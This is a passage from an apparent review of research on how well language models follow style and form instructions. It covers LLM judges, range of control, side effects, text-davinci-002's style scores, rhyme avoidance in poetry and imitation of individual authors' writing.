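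Wen and colleagues then compared the answers in pairs. One answer beats another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more. If one story meets only the length constraint and another meets only the mood constraint, neither beats the other. Further human checks left 9,145 pairs in which one answer beat the other.

The table gives results for human annotators and some of the judges, all working from checklists. The first two columns of figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The last column is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets every pair backwards.

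| Judge | Recognising satisfied constraints (F1) | Recognising violations (F1) | Ranking answers (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.609 means that Gemini-3-Pro ordered about 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, against about 88 per cent for people. The first column makes the judges look better than they are, because the answers satisfied 74.6 per cent of the constraints. A judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would have an F1 of roughly 0.85 for satisfied constraints and would never find a violation. Qwen-2.5-72B does little better. Such a lenient judge inflates adherence scores, most of all for the models that break the most constraints.

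Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst on style (genre, emotion, tone and narrative perspective) and situation (which includes playing a character), where they also fell furthest behind people. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no judgment may be too coarse for such constraints. This is a problem for creative writing, because a program can already check many of the constraints that judges handle well.

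The checklist helps the judge. GLM-4.6's ranking correlation was 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 without one. Taking the majority of five judgements raised the correlation with a checklist to 0.484. Judges did worse when requests had more constraints and when stronger models wrote the answers. The judges in the study are about a year old. Newer ones are probably better, but the answers they have to grade are also better.

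Other studies are more favourable. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found 89.9 per cent agreement between its judge and people, and 91.6 per cent between people. For genre, tone and style, the judge agreed with the combined human judgement slightly more than individual people agreed with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because combining several people's answers smooths out individual quirks. Still, the result suggests that part of the difficulty in measuring style comes from the question itself and would affect any method.

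According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), LLM ratings match human ratings closely when comparing whole story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately for single stories. Averaging over many stories cancels random errors. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough to show that one model writes sadder stories than another, but still be a poor guide to whether a particular story is sad.

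### Why high adherence can hide weak control

Even a perfect instrument would give full marks to the always-cheerful model described earlier, as long as every request was for cheerfulness. Asking for the opposite as well turns control into a number. Here are some invented figures for a model that likes to rhyme:

| Request | Poems that rhyme | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| A poem, with no mention of rhyme | 90% | not applicable |
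| A poem that rhymes | 98% | 98% |
| A poem that doesn't rhyme | 60% | 40% |

This model scores 98 per cent on a test that only asks for rhyming poems, but 40 per cent when asked for poems that don't rhyme, because 60 per cent of its poems still do. The range of control is the difference that the instruction makes to the share of poems that rhyme, which here is 98 − 60 = 38 percentage points out of a possible 100. Only 8 of those points come from asking for rhyme, because 90 per cent of the model's poems rhyme when the prompt doesn't mention it.

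Suppose a second model rhymes in 90 per cent of poems when asked to and 5 per cent when asked not to. Its range of control is 85 points, but it would score below the first model, 90 to 98, on a test that only asks for rhyming poems. A poet who sometimes wants rhyme and sometimes doesn't should prefer the second model.

The sentiment ratings from Ashok and Póczos gave some sign of this problem in real models, but their test of sensationalism shows it more clearly because both scores come from the same instruction-tuned version of Mistral. Asking for sensationalism raised the rating of its news continuations only from 7.08 to 7.20 out of 10, whereas in a test of writing on world news, the instruction raised the score from 6.79 to 7.89.

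*Harness-IF* (2026) looked for the same effect in coding agents, models that write and edit software. Twelve models attempted each of 60 tasks three times, producing 40,104 verdicts on whether a model had followed a rule. Every model scored higher on the rules overall than on the rules that went against its observed habits, by 5.81 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, followed 85.9 per cent of all rules and 78.6 per cent of the opposing ones. The overall figure includes the opposing rules, so the gap between them and the remaining rules must be wider. The effect could be larger or smaller for prose style than for coding rules.

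Opposite requests make measurement harder because the researcher has to distinguish two texts that the same model wrote about the same thing, and those texts share the model's habits. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* found that automatic measures of style were less accurate when one model had written both texts and only one of them followed a sample of the target style. A small measured range of control may therefore mean that the model barely responded, or that the measure failed to detect the response.

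### Measuring side effects

In their rewriting tests, Chang and colleagues used some simple geometry to put numbers on miscalibration and side effects. Each property of a text, such as reading difficulty or formality, gets a value from 0 to 1, so a text becomes a point. Call the original text z₀, the text the user wants z*, and the text the model produces ẑ. Then

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = (part of z* − ẑ along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

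orthogonality = (part of z* − ẑ at right angles to the requested direction) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The double bars stand for length, and both parts count as positive. Steering error is how far the model missed. Miscalibration is a share of the change requested, while orthogonality, which measures side effects, is a share of the change the model made.

Suppose a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model produces a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.7. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, which the user didn't request. The total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

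Llama 3.3 70B's median of 0.718 therefore corresponds to moving about as far sideways as forwards. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each property at random.

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read and didn't mention formality, it tended to make the text more formal as a side effect. Steering error was 0.404 when the request went with this tendency (harder and more formal, for example) and 0.535 when it went against it (harder but less formal). A test made up of common requests would contain few of the second kind, so it would make the model look better. Chang and colleagues avoided this by sampling the possible goals evenly.

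Scores for side effects and miscalibration need to be read together, because the safest way for a model to avoid side effects is to leave the text unchanged. In a simpler version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B returned the original text word for word in 13.2 per cent of cases. When the researchers trained it only to reduce orthogonality, the measure of side effects, average orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463.

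The study measures only properties that a formula can calculate. Extending the method to irony or an author's voice would require classifiers or judges to place texts on the scale, and their errors would look like side effects.

### Phrasings, samples and quality

Testing a model on only one wording of a request can make it look better or worse than it is. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, gave each IFEval prompt ten close variants. Some reworded the request, some added a harmless extra requirement, and some changed the task or a detail such as the word count. GPT-5 scored 95.9 per cent on the original prompts. When it had to pass all ten variants to get credit, its score fell to about 78 per cent, a relative drop of 18.3 per cent. It was still the most reliable of the 46 models, and the weakest model's score fell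 by 61.8 per cent.

These drops overstate how sensitive models are to wording, because passing all ten variants is harder than passing one even if the wording makes no difference. A model with an independent 97.6 per cent chance of passing each variant would pass all ten about 78 per cent of the time. But the ranking of the models also changed. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th on the original test to 7th on the harder one, so the variants measure something that a single wording misses. The average over the variants is also worth reporting, because it separates the two effects.

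Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so with 50 poems for each request, the 38-point range of control in the rhyme example would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Repeated attempts can also show what a model can write but rarely does. When Chang and colleagues kept the best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, its median orthogonality was 0.673, better than that of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B with one attempt.

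Finally, a model can satisfy a constraint by making the text worse. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested models on instructions to hide a detectable pattern in their answers. On one kind of instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's pattern was detectable every time. But by a standard measure, its text was about ten times as unpredictable as other models' text, which is usually a sign of unnatural writing. An LLM judge also gave it the lowest quality score of any model tested.

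Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air are two tuned versions of the same base model. Rufus-Air scored 95.4 per cent on IFEval against 83.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, but its win rate in a comparison of creative writing was lower, at 53.0 per cent against 60.3. A writer choosing between them by IFEval score could easily pick the one that did worse at creative writing. Their training differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that learning to follow constraints made the writing worse.

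A sound test of control would therefore report:

- the unprompted baseline, meaning how often the property appears when nobody asks for it
- results for opposite requests, and the difference between them
- several phrasings of each request, with both the average and the share of cases in which every phrasing worked
- repeated samples, with a margin of error
- quality beside adherence, including any changes to properties that the request didn't mention

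## How well did instruction-tuned GPT-3 follow style and structure?

*Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored text-davinci-002's responses to a large set of simple requests for a style or a structure. OpenAI had tuned this version of GPT-3 on highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning. The study used several phrasings and repeated samples, but it had no unprompted baseline.

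The scores for instruction-tuned GPT-3 are now out of date. By early 2026, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reported that every model it tested met broad style constraints with near-perfect accuracy. But Lu and colleagues published their full prompt list and most of their scores, so readers can still see where control was weak in an early tuned model and check some of their explanations.

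### Prompts and ratings

The researchers took their list of styles from readers' advisory, the library practice of recommending books by how they read. The list covers writing style, tone, mood, characterisation, pacing, plot and genre. Tone is the author's attitude to the topic, and mood is how the text makes a reader feel. For structure, they tested exact counts, descriptive words such as "long" and "concise", and the layout of code, emails and academic papers.

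Each prompt contained one style or structure requirement, as in "Write a humorous passage about love". The researchers varied the subject and wording to make 288 prompts, 178 for style and 110 for structure. They generated ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which the model fairly often chooses less probable tokens.

Three crowd workers rated each output in the style tests. They saw the prompt and a definition of the style, then rated how much they agreed that the response fulfilled the prompt, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). An average score of 1 means workers somewhat agreed. They also rated how difficult each prompt would be to answer.

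The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.31. The score of a single output is therefore unreliable. Each prompt's score averages 30 ratings, which cancels much of the random disagreement but can't correct a misreading that most workers shared.

The paper labels the margins beside most scores as standard errors, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, because some are above 1 and the standard error for ten outputs on this scale can't exceed about 0.67. The true standard errors would then be about a third as large as the printed figures. This makes the biggest differences in the study more convincing than they look, though many of the small ones could still be due to chance.

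### Which styles worked

The table shows the highest and lowest scores for five of the seven aspects. Most scores are averages over several subjects and wordings, but the scores for inspirational, satirical and surprised each come from a single prompt.

| Aspect | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | inspirational, 1.77 | satirical, −0.80 |
| Mood | happy, 1.41 | surprised, −0.07 |
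| Plot | tragedy, 1.36 | comedy, −0.23 |
| Genre | dystopian, 1.57 | historical and literary fiction, 0.70 each |
| Pacing | fast, 1.05 | slow, 0.72 |

Among the four basic tones, optimistic scored 1.58, dramatic 1.35 and sad 1.23, while humorous scored −0.11. Irony (0.23) and passive aggression (−0.10) also scored low. Lu and colleagues suggest that the successful tones have plenty of stock material for a model to reuse, and note that the outputs were often repetitive. Irony and passive aggression need a second meaning beyond the literal one, which stock phrases don't supply.

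Some of the high scores are good evidence of control. The model scored 1.70 when asked for a bleak passage about love and 1.67 when asked for an uplifting one. A model that always wrote cheerfully about love couldn't do well on both.

The evidence on pacing is weaker. The model often wrote a fast story when the prompt asked for a slow one, so part of its score for fast stories probably came from a tendency to write them by default. Measuring how much would have required a prompt that didn't specify a pace.

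The tragedy score also overstates how well the model wrote tragedies. The model couldn't produce comedies or tragedies in the classical sense, so the researchers widened the definitions to include any story that was funny or sad. One of their examples is a story in which two cats love each other, one dies and the other decides never to love again. Comedy scored below zero even under the wider definition.

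Models have become better at humour since then, though how much depends on the task. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, showed ChatGPT 3.5 fifty headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and asked for twenty more in that style. Students who didn't know which were which rated the model's headlines 2.37 on average and the newspaper's 2.49, on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that could easily be chance. This was an easier test, because a headline is much shorter than a passage and fifty examples show the style far better than the word "satirical" does.

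*The Roast of GPT4o* (Lemmens, Genette and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between ratings of GPT-4o's celebrity roasts and ratings of human ones. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), however, people rated models' answers in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, below middling human answers.

### How much the subject mattered

Lu and colleagues paired each writing style with three subjects. The table shows a selection. Cells with two scores give one for each of two wordings, such as "a flowery passage" and "a passage with a flowery writing style".

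| Requested style | Sunsets | Strawberries | Writing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 0.27, 0.40 | 1.47, 1.50 | 1.67, 1.53 |
| Prosaic | 0.07 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Flowery | 1.03, 1.27 | 0.63, 0.97 | 1.03, −0.13 |
| Poetic | 1.77 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

Functional prose scored 0.27 when the subject was sunsets and 1.67 when it was writing a paper. That gap is more than six times its standard error (taking the printed margins as standard deviations), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. One passage about sunsets that was meant to be functional described rays shining through the trees and beautiful colours, and then the model repeated the same two sentences. The subject seems to have influenced the style more than the instruction did.

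The researchers conclude that the model may rely on associations between styles and subjects rather than a general concept of each style that applies to any subject. The sunset scores fit this, as do the scores for historical fiction, which were 0.77 for lovers and −0.20 for cats. One of the cat stories was about alley cats setting off for the country, and nothing in it suggested a particular period.

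But several of the other examples are weaker than the paper's wording suggests. According to the paper, the model cannot write ornately about writing a paper, yet those outputs scored 0.83, close to "somewhat agree". The paper also lists poetic writing about strawberries as a failure, though it scored 1.10.

A third claim is that the model can't write about lovers "Overcoming the Monster", one of the seven basic plots in the test, but can write about cats doing it. The story about lovers scored 0.37 and the one about cats scored 0.70, a difference smaller than its standard error. With different wording, the story about lovers scored 1.00.

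Wording also mattered in the writing-style test. Asking for a "flowery passage" about writing a paper scored 1.03, while asking for one "with a flowery writing style" scored −0.13, though most people would treat these as the same request. A user who tried only one of them could misjudge how well the model follows style instructions.

### Style as topic

When text-davinci-002 failed to write in a requested style, it often wrote about that style instead. For a "humorous" passage about love, it wrote that love has plenty of room for humour and that everyone benefits from a good laugh, but it included no jokes. In a "comedy" about two lovers, both secretly wanted to be comedians. When asked to make the reader angry, the model wrote that love can cause anger and frustration.

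Lu and colleagues saw this more often with the styles that scored badly, and suggest that the model treats the style as a topic when it can't produce the effect. This is plausible, since a passage that contains the word "funny" is a likely continuation of a request for something funny. However, they chose their examples by hand and didn't count how often the confusion occurred.

It can also mislead raters. In a side experiment, the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.4, which made the model stick more closely to its most probable tokens. All ten humorous passages about love then began in one of two ways. Five called love a "many splendored thing" that can be a pain in the neck, and their ratings averaged −0.13. The other five began by saying that love "can also be quite funny at times", and their ratings averaged 1.4.

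The rest of each passage may explain the difference, but perhaps some workers gave credit for the announcement. If so, the low humour scores at the usual temperature are slightly too high.

Workers' difficulty ratings didn't predict where the model would fail. Their rank correlation with the scores was −0.15, where −1 would mean that the model always did worse on prompts rated harder. For example, workers thought a comedy plot was easy and a dystopian story hard, but the model did better on the dystopian story.

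The researchers take this as a sign that prompts are difficult for people and models for different reasons. That may be right, but the workers were guessing at difficulty and didn't write anything themselves. People also tend to think being funny is easier than it is. Comparing the model's scores with those of human writers on the same prompts would have been a better test.

### Counts, lengths and layouts

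A program scored the structural tests by counting words, sentences or paragraphs, so the results did not depend on opinions about style. The researchers checked its counts by hand. Prompts asked for a sentence of five, ten or twenty words, a paragraph with that many sentences, or a passage with that many paragraphs. The model missed the exact number 46 per cent of the time when asked for five, 78 per cent for ten and 100 per cent for twenty.

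Those poor adherence scores understate the model's control over length. Its outputs were often close to the requested length and got longer when the requested number went up. A writer could have relied on it fairly well for roughly twenty sentences, but would have had to edit every time to get exactly twenty. A person writing without counting would probably miss twenty quite often too.

Models have become much better at counting. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 met 96.0 per cent of IFEval's constraints on the number of words, and 88.0 per cent when it had to pass all ten variants of a prompt. But most of those constraints set a limit rather than an exact number, which makes them easier to meet.

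Descriptive words gave looser control over length. Requests for long, detailed or in-depth passages typically produced more sentences than requests for short, brief or concise ones. But passages requested as "long" varied greatly, and about 20 per cent of the time they overlapped in length with "short" ones. Lu and colleagues point out that "long" is relative, and that texts people describe as long also vary in length. A numerical target at least specifies the length the user wants.

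Layout depended on the type of document. Emails had the right form, except that one in ten lacked a signature. Most code did too, but when the prompt was "Write Python code that plays the game of war", nine of the ten responses listed the steps of the card game instead of giving a program. This didn't happen when the prompt began with "Code" instead of "Write", or when the language was C.

When asked to write an academic paper, the model rarely divided it into sections, even though the researchers would have accepted almost any sensible division. They suspect that emails and code are often labeled as such in the training text, while academic papers seldom are. That would explain why the model could not connect the term "academic paper" with a sectioned structure, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

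### Three additions to the prompt

The researchers tried three ways of helping the model without training it further. They used seven prompts, one for each aspect of style, and put extra text before the request:

- A definition, which for humour was "a light, playful, and funny tone".
- A demonstration, meaning one good answer to a similar prompt. For humour this was a passage about life that begins with the proverb about lemons and lemonade, then has the narrator sell the lemonade in a rich neighbourhood, invest in crypto and retire before 30.
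- The same demonstration followed by an explanation of why it works. This one pointed to the unrealistic twist on a familiar proverb and to the deadpan delivery.

All three raised the average score, mostly by improving the humorous passage. Lu and colleagues describe the results as still far below optimal and consider such prompts unnatural for ordinary users.

If mainly humour improved, the average could not have risen much. The seven prompts averaged 0.77 without help, and the humorous one scored −0.5. Even if it had risen to a perfect 2 with the others unchanged, the average would have reached only 1.13. The gain for humour alone may have been large, but the paper's chart shows only the averages.

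The definition helped even though the model's training data presumably included many thousands of uses of "humorous" to mean funny. The definition may have worked by making it clearer that "humorous" described the manner of the passage instead of its topic. A demonstration can do this too, and it also gives the model a pattern to copy. The study doesn't separate these effects.

Later models seem to need less of this help. In the *SemEval-2026 Task 1* competition (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), 37 teams submitted systems for writing jokes and captions, and people chose the funnier of two outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts tied for first place in every part, and most elaborate systems were barely distinguishable from it.

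### Was tuning responsible?

Lu and colleagues also gave the seven style prompts to three other large models, OPT, BLOOM and GLM. OPT and BLOOM were base models. All three did much worse than text-davinci-002. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of training on instructions and partly to noisier training text.

More than half of the outputs from each of these models were degenerate, for example because the model repeated the prompt. The researchers removed such outputs from the rating task and gave them −2 automatically. If d is the share of degenerate outputs and u is the average score of the usable ones, then

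reported mean = −2d + (1 − d)u

and therefore

u = (reported mean + 2d) / (1 − d)

For OPT, this gives (−0.94 + 1.06) / 0.47, or about 0.26. The last column of the table shows the result for each model.

| Model | Degenerate outputs | Reported mean | Implied mean of usable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| OPT | 53% | −0.94 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM | 71% | −1.41 | 0.03 |
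| GLM | 57% | −1.01 | 0.30 |

The reported gap between text-davinci-002 and the other models is 1.7 to 2.2 points, but among usable outputs it is only about 0.5 to 0.7. So roughly two thirds to three quarters of the reported gap comes from the degenerate outputs, which don't answer the request at all.

That failure matters to users, and removing it may be the most useful thing tuning does. But it is a different problem from answering in the wrong style. One would also expect it from a base model given a bare instruction, and the comparison didn't include prompts written to suit base models.

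The remaining gap is hard to interpret. If the other models made ten attempts at each prompt, the averages for usable outputs are based on only about 33 texts for OPT, 20 for BLOOM and 30 for GLM. Those texts may come mainly from the easier prompts, which would make the models look better than they are.

Shorter length limits put OPT and the other models at a disadvantage to text-davinci-002. OPT could write at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words, and the others around 250, while text-davinci-002 could write 1,024. Four of the seven prompts asked for a story, and a story that stops after 100 words may well seem to fail at plot or pacing.

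GLM isn't a clean example of an untuned model either. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *GLM-130B* that 5 per cent of the model's training tokens came from 74 datasets of tasks with instructions attached. Some of this data came from the T0 collection, and OpenAI had found that a model trained on that collection did relatively poorly on its customers' prompts. About half of GLM's training text was Chinese, so it had seen less English than its size suggests. The wrong kind of instruction data, too little of it, or something else about the model could explain why 57 per cent of its outputs were degenerate.

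The test included neither untuned GPT-3 nor code-davinci-002, the base model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002, although these would have been the most helpful comparisons. Without them, the effect of tuning can't be separated from differences in size and training data. Models of similar size can differ a good deal before any tuning. Zeng and colleagues report that GLM beat the original GPT-3 on many English benchmarks, while OPT and BLOOM did not.

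The tests of model size have a similar flaw. Smaller tuned versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, generally got lower style scores than text-davinci-002. But they belonged to OpenAI's earlier 001 series, while text-davinci-002 had a newer base model, so the models differed in more than size.

Lu and colleagues saw OPT, BLOOM and GLM confuse style with topic, as text-davinci-002 did. Instruction tuning therefore probably didn't create this confusion in text-davinci-002, and the supervised tuning that OpenAI used at the time hadn't removed it.

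## Can current models write in a requested form or in a given author's style?

Lu and colleagues got some of their worst results from single style words such as "satirical" and "humorous". Newer models almost never fail tests of broad style words, although in some of those tests they would probably have written in the requested style anyway. Models fail more often when a request goes against their strong habits, such as a request for unrhymed verse, or when the style is hard to describe, such as a particular person's way of writing.

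### Broad style words

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* tested seven models on 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Each prompt listed between 1 and 20 constraints from a set of 21. The table shows how often four of the models met five of the constraints.

| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
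|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use positive language | 99.95% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Use the given tone | 99.95% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | 69.0% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| Hit a set level of reading ease | 80.5% | 41.7% | 54.0% | 60.2% |
| Put the body into dashed lists | 98.6% | 7.0% | 42.2% | 66.3% |

The score for positive language is weak evidence of control. The instruction asked for words like "opportunity" and ruled out words like "problem" in texts about new phones and savings accounts. Such texts are usually upbeat anyway, and the benchmark had no baseline for how upbeat the models were by default. Marketing copy often uses superlatives, and when the instruction was to avoid them, the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed only 66 to 79 per cent of answers across the seven models. Default style probably explains part of the gap between the two scores, but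 the superlatives rule is also more complicated because it allows superlatives that have a source.

Tone is a better test. When a prompt specified a tone, the researchers chose it at random from four, including "empathetic and apologetic" and "enthusiastic and inspiring", so a model that always wrote enthusiastically should have failed many of these prompts. But the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the pass mark was only 5, which meant neutral. The results therefore show that the models rarely wrote in a plainly wrong tone, but not that they wrote convincingly in the requested one.

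Several models did far worse on dashed lists than on tone, although a dashed list is much easier to describe. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 8B scored 7, so model size doesn't explain the failures. The checking program required at least half of an answer's lines to begin with a dash, so an answer could fail for using asterisks as bullets or for adding a heading and an introductory sentence to a short list. Some prompts also asked for a body of two or three paragraphs, which is hard to combine with a list.

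All of the tasks were commercial, so these scores say little about fiction or poetry.

### Rhyme and other poetic forms

Poetry makes a model's habits easy to see, because many poetic forms have rules that a program can check. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, collected 2,880 poems each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts that combined 24 forms or styles with about 40 subjects and three wordings. The researchers compared these with about 3,700 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

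The models did well on length. Their typical sonnet had 14 lines, their typical villanelle 19 and their typical sestina 39, as the forms require. GPT-4 kept to these lengths more consistently than either GPT-3.5 or the human poets, who sometimes broke the rules on purpose. The models did worse on limericks, which should have five lines. The median response had 25, usually because the model wrote several limericks in a row.

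In one case, GPT-4 answered a request for a limerick with five quatrains (four-line stanzas) in rhymed couplets. The poem mostly used iambic metre, which alternates unstressed and stressed syllables, instead of the limerick's bouncier rhythm. Walsh and colleagues regard this as the models' default poetic style, which sometimes appears even when the prompt names another form. Quatrains made up 60 per cent of GPT-4's stanzas and 17 per cent of the human poets'. About 90 per cent of each model's poems had at least one end rhyme, compared with 65 per cent of the human poems. These comparisons are approximate because the human and model collections had different mixtures of forms (the human collection had 856 sonnets and only 7 limericks).

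In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) asked nine models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for poems that don't rhyme, and collected 15,018 poems. A program counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40 per cent of its lines rhymed exactly. When checked against human labels, the program was right about 88 per cent of the poems it marked as rhymed, and it found 90 per cent of the rhymed poems.

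Asking for unrhymed verse reduced the share of the models' poems that rhymed to 53 per cent, from 95 per cent when the prompt didn't mention rhyme. With that instruction, 88 per cent of Gemini Pro's poems still rhymed, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models, 36 for the ChatGPT models and 25 for Llama. Among poems by postwar poets in Heuser's historical collection, 4 per cent rhymed.

That average combines different kinds of failure. Five of the eight prompts explicitly told the model not to rhyme. The other three asked for free verse, blank verse (unrhymed lines in a regular metre) or the style of Walt Whitman, so the model had to know what the term or name implied. Every model family except ChatGPT tended to rhyme its blank verse, but the ChatGPT models rhymed more in the style of Whitman than some models that had failed on blank verse. A poet who asks for blank verse and gets rhymes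 could try "does not rhyme" before giving up on the model.

Heuser's models are no longer current, and there is less evidence on how well the newest ones avoid rhyme. Tests from 2026 focus on whether models can produce difficult sound patterns, which they have to infer from spelling. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), models marked the rhymes in poems in seven languages. Claude did best in four of them, but it came close to the level of agreement between human annotators only in French. Some errors look like the default style again. For example, one model treated a ballad as a series of rhyming couplets when only its alternate lines rhyme.

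In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), fewer than 4 per cent of the Modern Greek poems that models wrote on their own met the rhyme requirements. When the researchers added a program that worked out the sounds and had the model try again, the success rate rose to as much as 73.1 per cent. The models could evidently find suitable rhymes fairly often, but needed help to tell when they had found one.

Chinese *ci* poetry is harder still, because each of its set forms fixes the pattern of tones as well as the line lengths. *CCiV* (2026) reports that tone patterns remained a central difficulty for 17 models across 30 of these forms. Prompts that took account of the form helped the stronger models but sometimes made weaker ones worse. Formal correctness was only weakly related to artistic quality, so filtering out poems with metrical errors won't necessarily select the better ones.

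### Describing the form more precisely

Modern Korean free verse has no fixed metre for a program to check, but human and model-written poems still differ in measurable ways. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2026) reports that the models' lines were more even in length, ended in a narrower range of forms, used more connecting words and followed standard spacing rules more closely.

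The researchers turned these differences into five instructions. They asked the model to match the length of a human reference poem, vary its line endings and use fewer connectives, and they allowed it to write uneven lines and bend the spacing rules. The ordinary prompt already included the reference poem, so the instructions were the only change.

Five native speakers studying Korean literature then ranked the poems in 40 sets of three by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote from the ordinary prompt and one it wrote with the extra instructions. First place earned two points and second place one, for a maximum of 80. Poems from the ordinary prompt averaged 26.2 points, those written with the extra instructions 45.0 and the human poems 48.8. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but with five judges who often disagreed, the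 study could have missed a real difference.

In poems by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, instructions on length, unevenness of lines, variety of endings and use of connectives moved the models at least 72 per cent of the way from their usual habits to the human average. The instruction on spacing moved them only 13 per cent of the way. It merely permitted departures from the rules, but so did the instruction on uneven lines, so the permissive wording may not fully explain the small effect on spacing.

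A model can fail at "write a modern Korean poem" largely because the request leaves too much to its defaults. Most people who want a particular style can't list measured differences, so the natural alternative is to show the model examples.

### An ordinary person's style

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick up a style from examples alone. It used writing by 400 people who weren't famous: 150 email writers, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 news journalists. In each test, a model received five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then had to write the summarized text in the person's style. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each produced more than 40,000 imitations.

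No people judged the results. The researchers used four automatic measures instead:

- Verification, in which a trained classifier decided whether the imitation and the real text had the same author.
- Attribution, in which another classifier picked the five likeliest authors from everyone in that genre.
- Distance in style, based on features such as word choice and sentence structure.
- AI detection, using the commercial tool GPTZero.

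Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models with only the summary and no samples. This baseline changes how to interpret the apparently clear split between formal and informal writing in the verification scores. The table gives averages for those four models.

| Genre | Verified as the same author, with five samples | With no samples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96.3% | 93.7% | about 3 |
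| Email | 96.4% | 85.4% | about 11 |
| Reddit | 61.3% | 53.2% | about 8 |
| Blogs | 18.8% | 9.1% | about 10 |

A model that had never seen a journalist's writing passed as that journalist 94 per cent of the time, so it can't have been imitating the journalist's style. The imitation and the real article shared their content, and news writing probably varies less from one person to another. Writing samples helped about as much with blogs as with emails, but the models still did badly on blogs. The classifier isn't an obvious cause, since it was right 91.4 per cent of the time on real blog posts.

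Attribution results suggest that the models picked up some of the bloggers' style. When the models were given five samples, the classifier ranked the right blogger in its top five for 40 per cent of imitations, compared with 18 per cent with no samples and 5 per cent by chance. However, the imitations could seldom pass as the blogger's own work.

Giving the models more samples, up to ten, made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. For emails, attribution fell from 69 to 36 per cent, perhaps because samples on one topic show less of a person's range. Someone who wants a model to copy her style may therefore do better with a few varied pieces than with several similar ones.

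Stronger models haven't clearly solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They chose reviewers with especially consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. They then represented each text's style as a set of numbers and measured how far apart the texts were. Real reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.265 of the reviewer's real writing.

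Most of the models had difficulty imitating an author's style from samples. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat their own. Copying brings a text closer to the author's style by almost any measure, so a test of imitation needs to check for copying separately.

### Imitating novelists

Famous authors should be easier to imitate, because models' training data probably includes their books, or at least plenty of writing about them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared models with 28 trained writers at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Alice Munro, Cormac McCarthy and Sally Rooney. All but one of the 28 had a Master of Fine Arts in writing or were studying for one.

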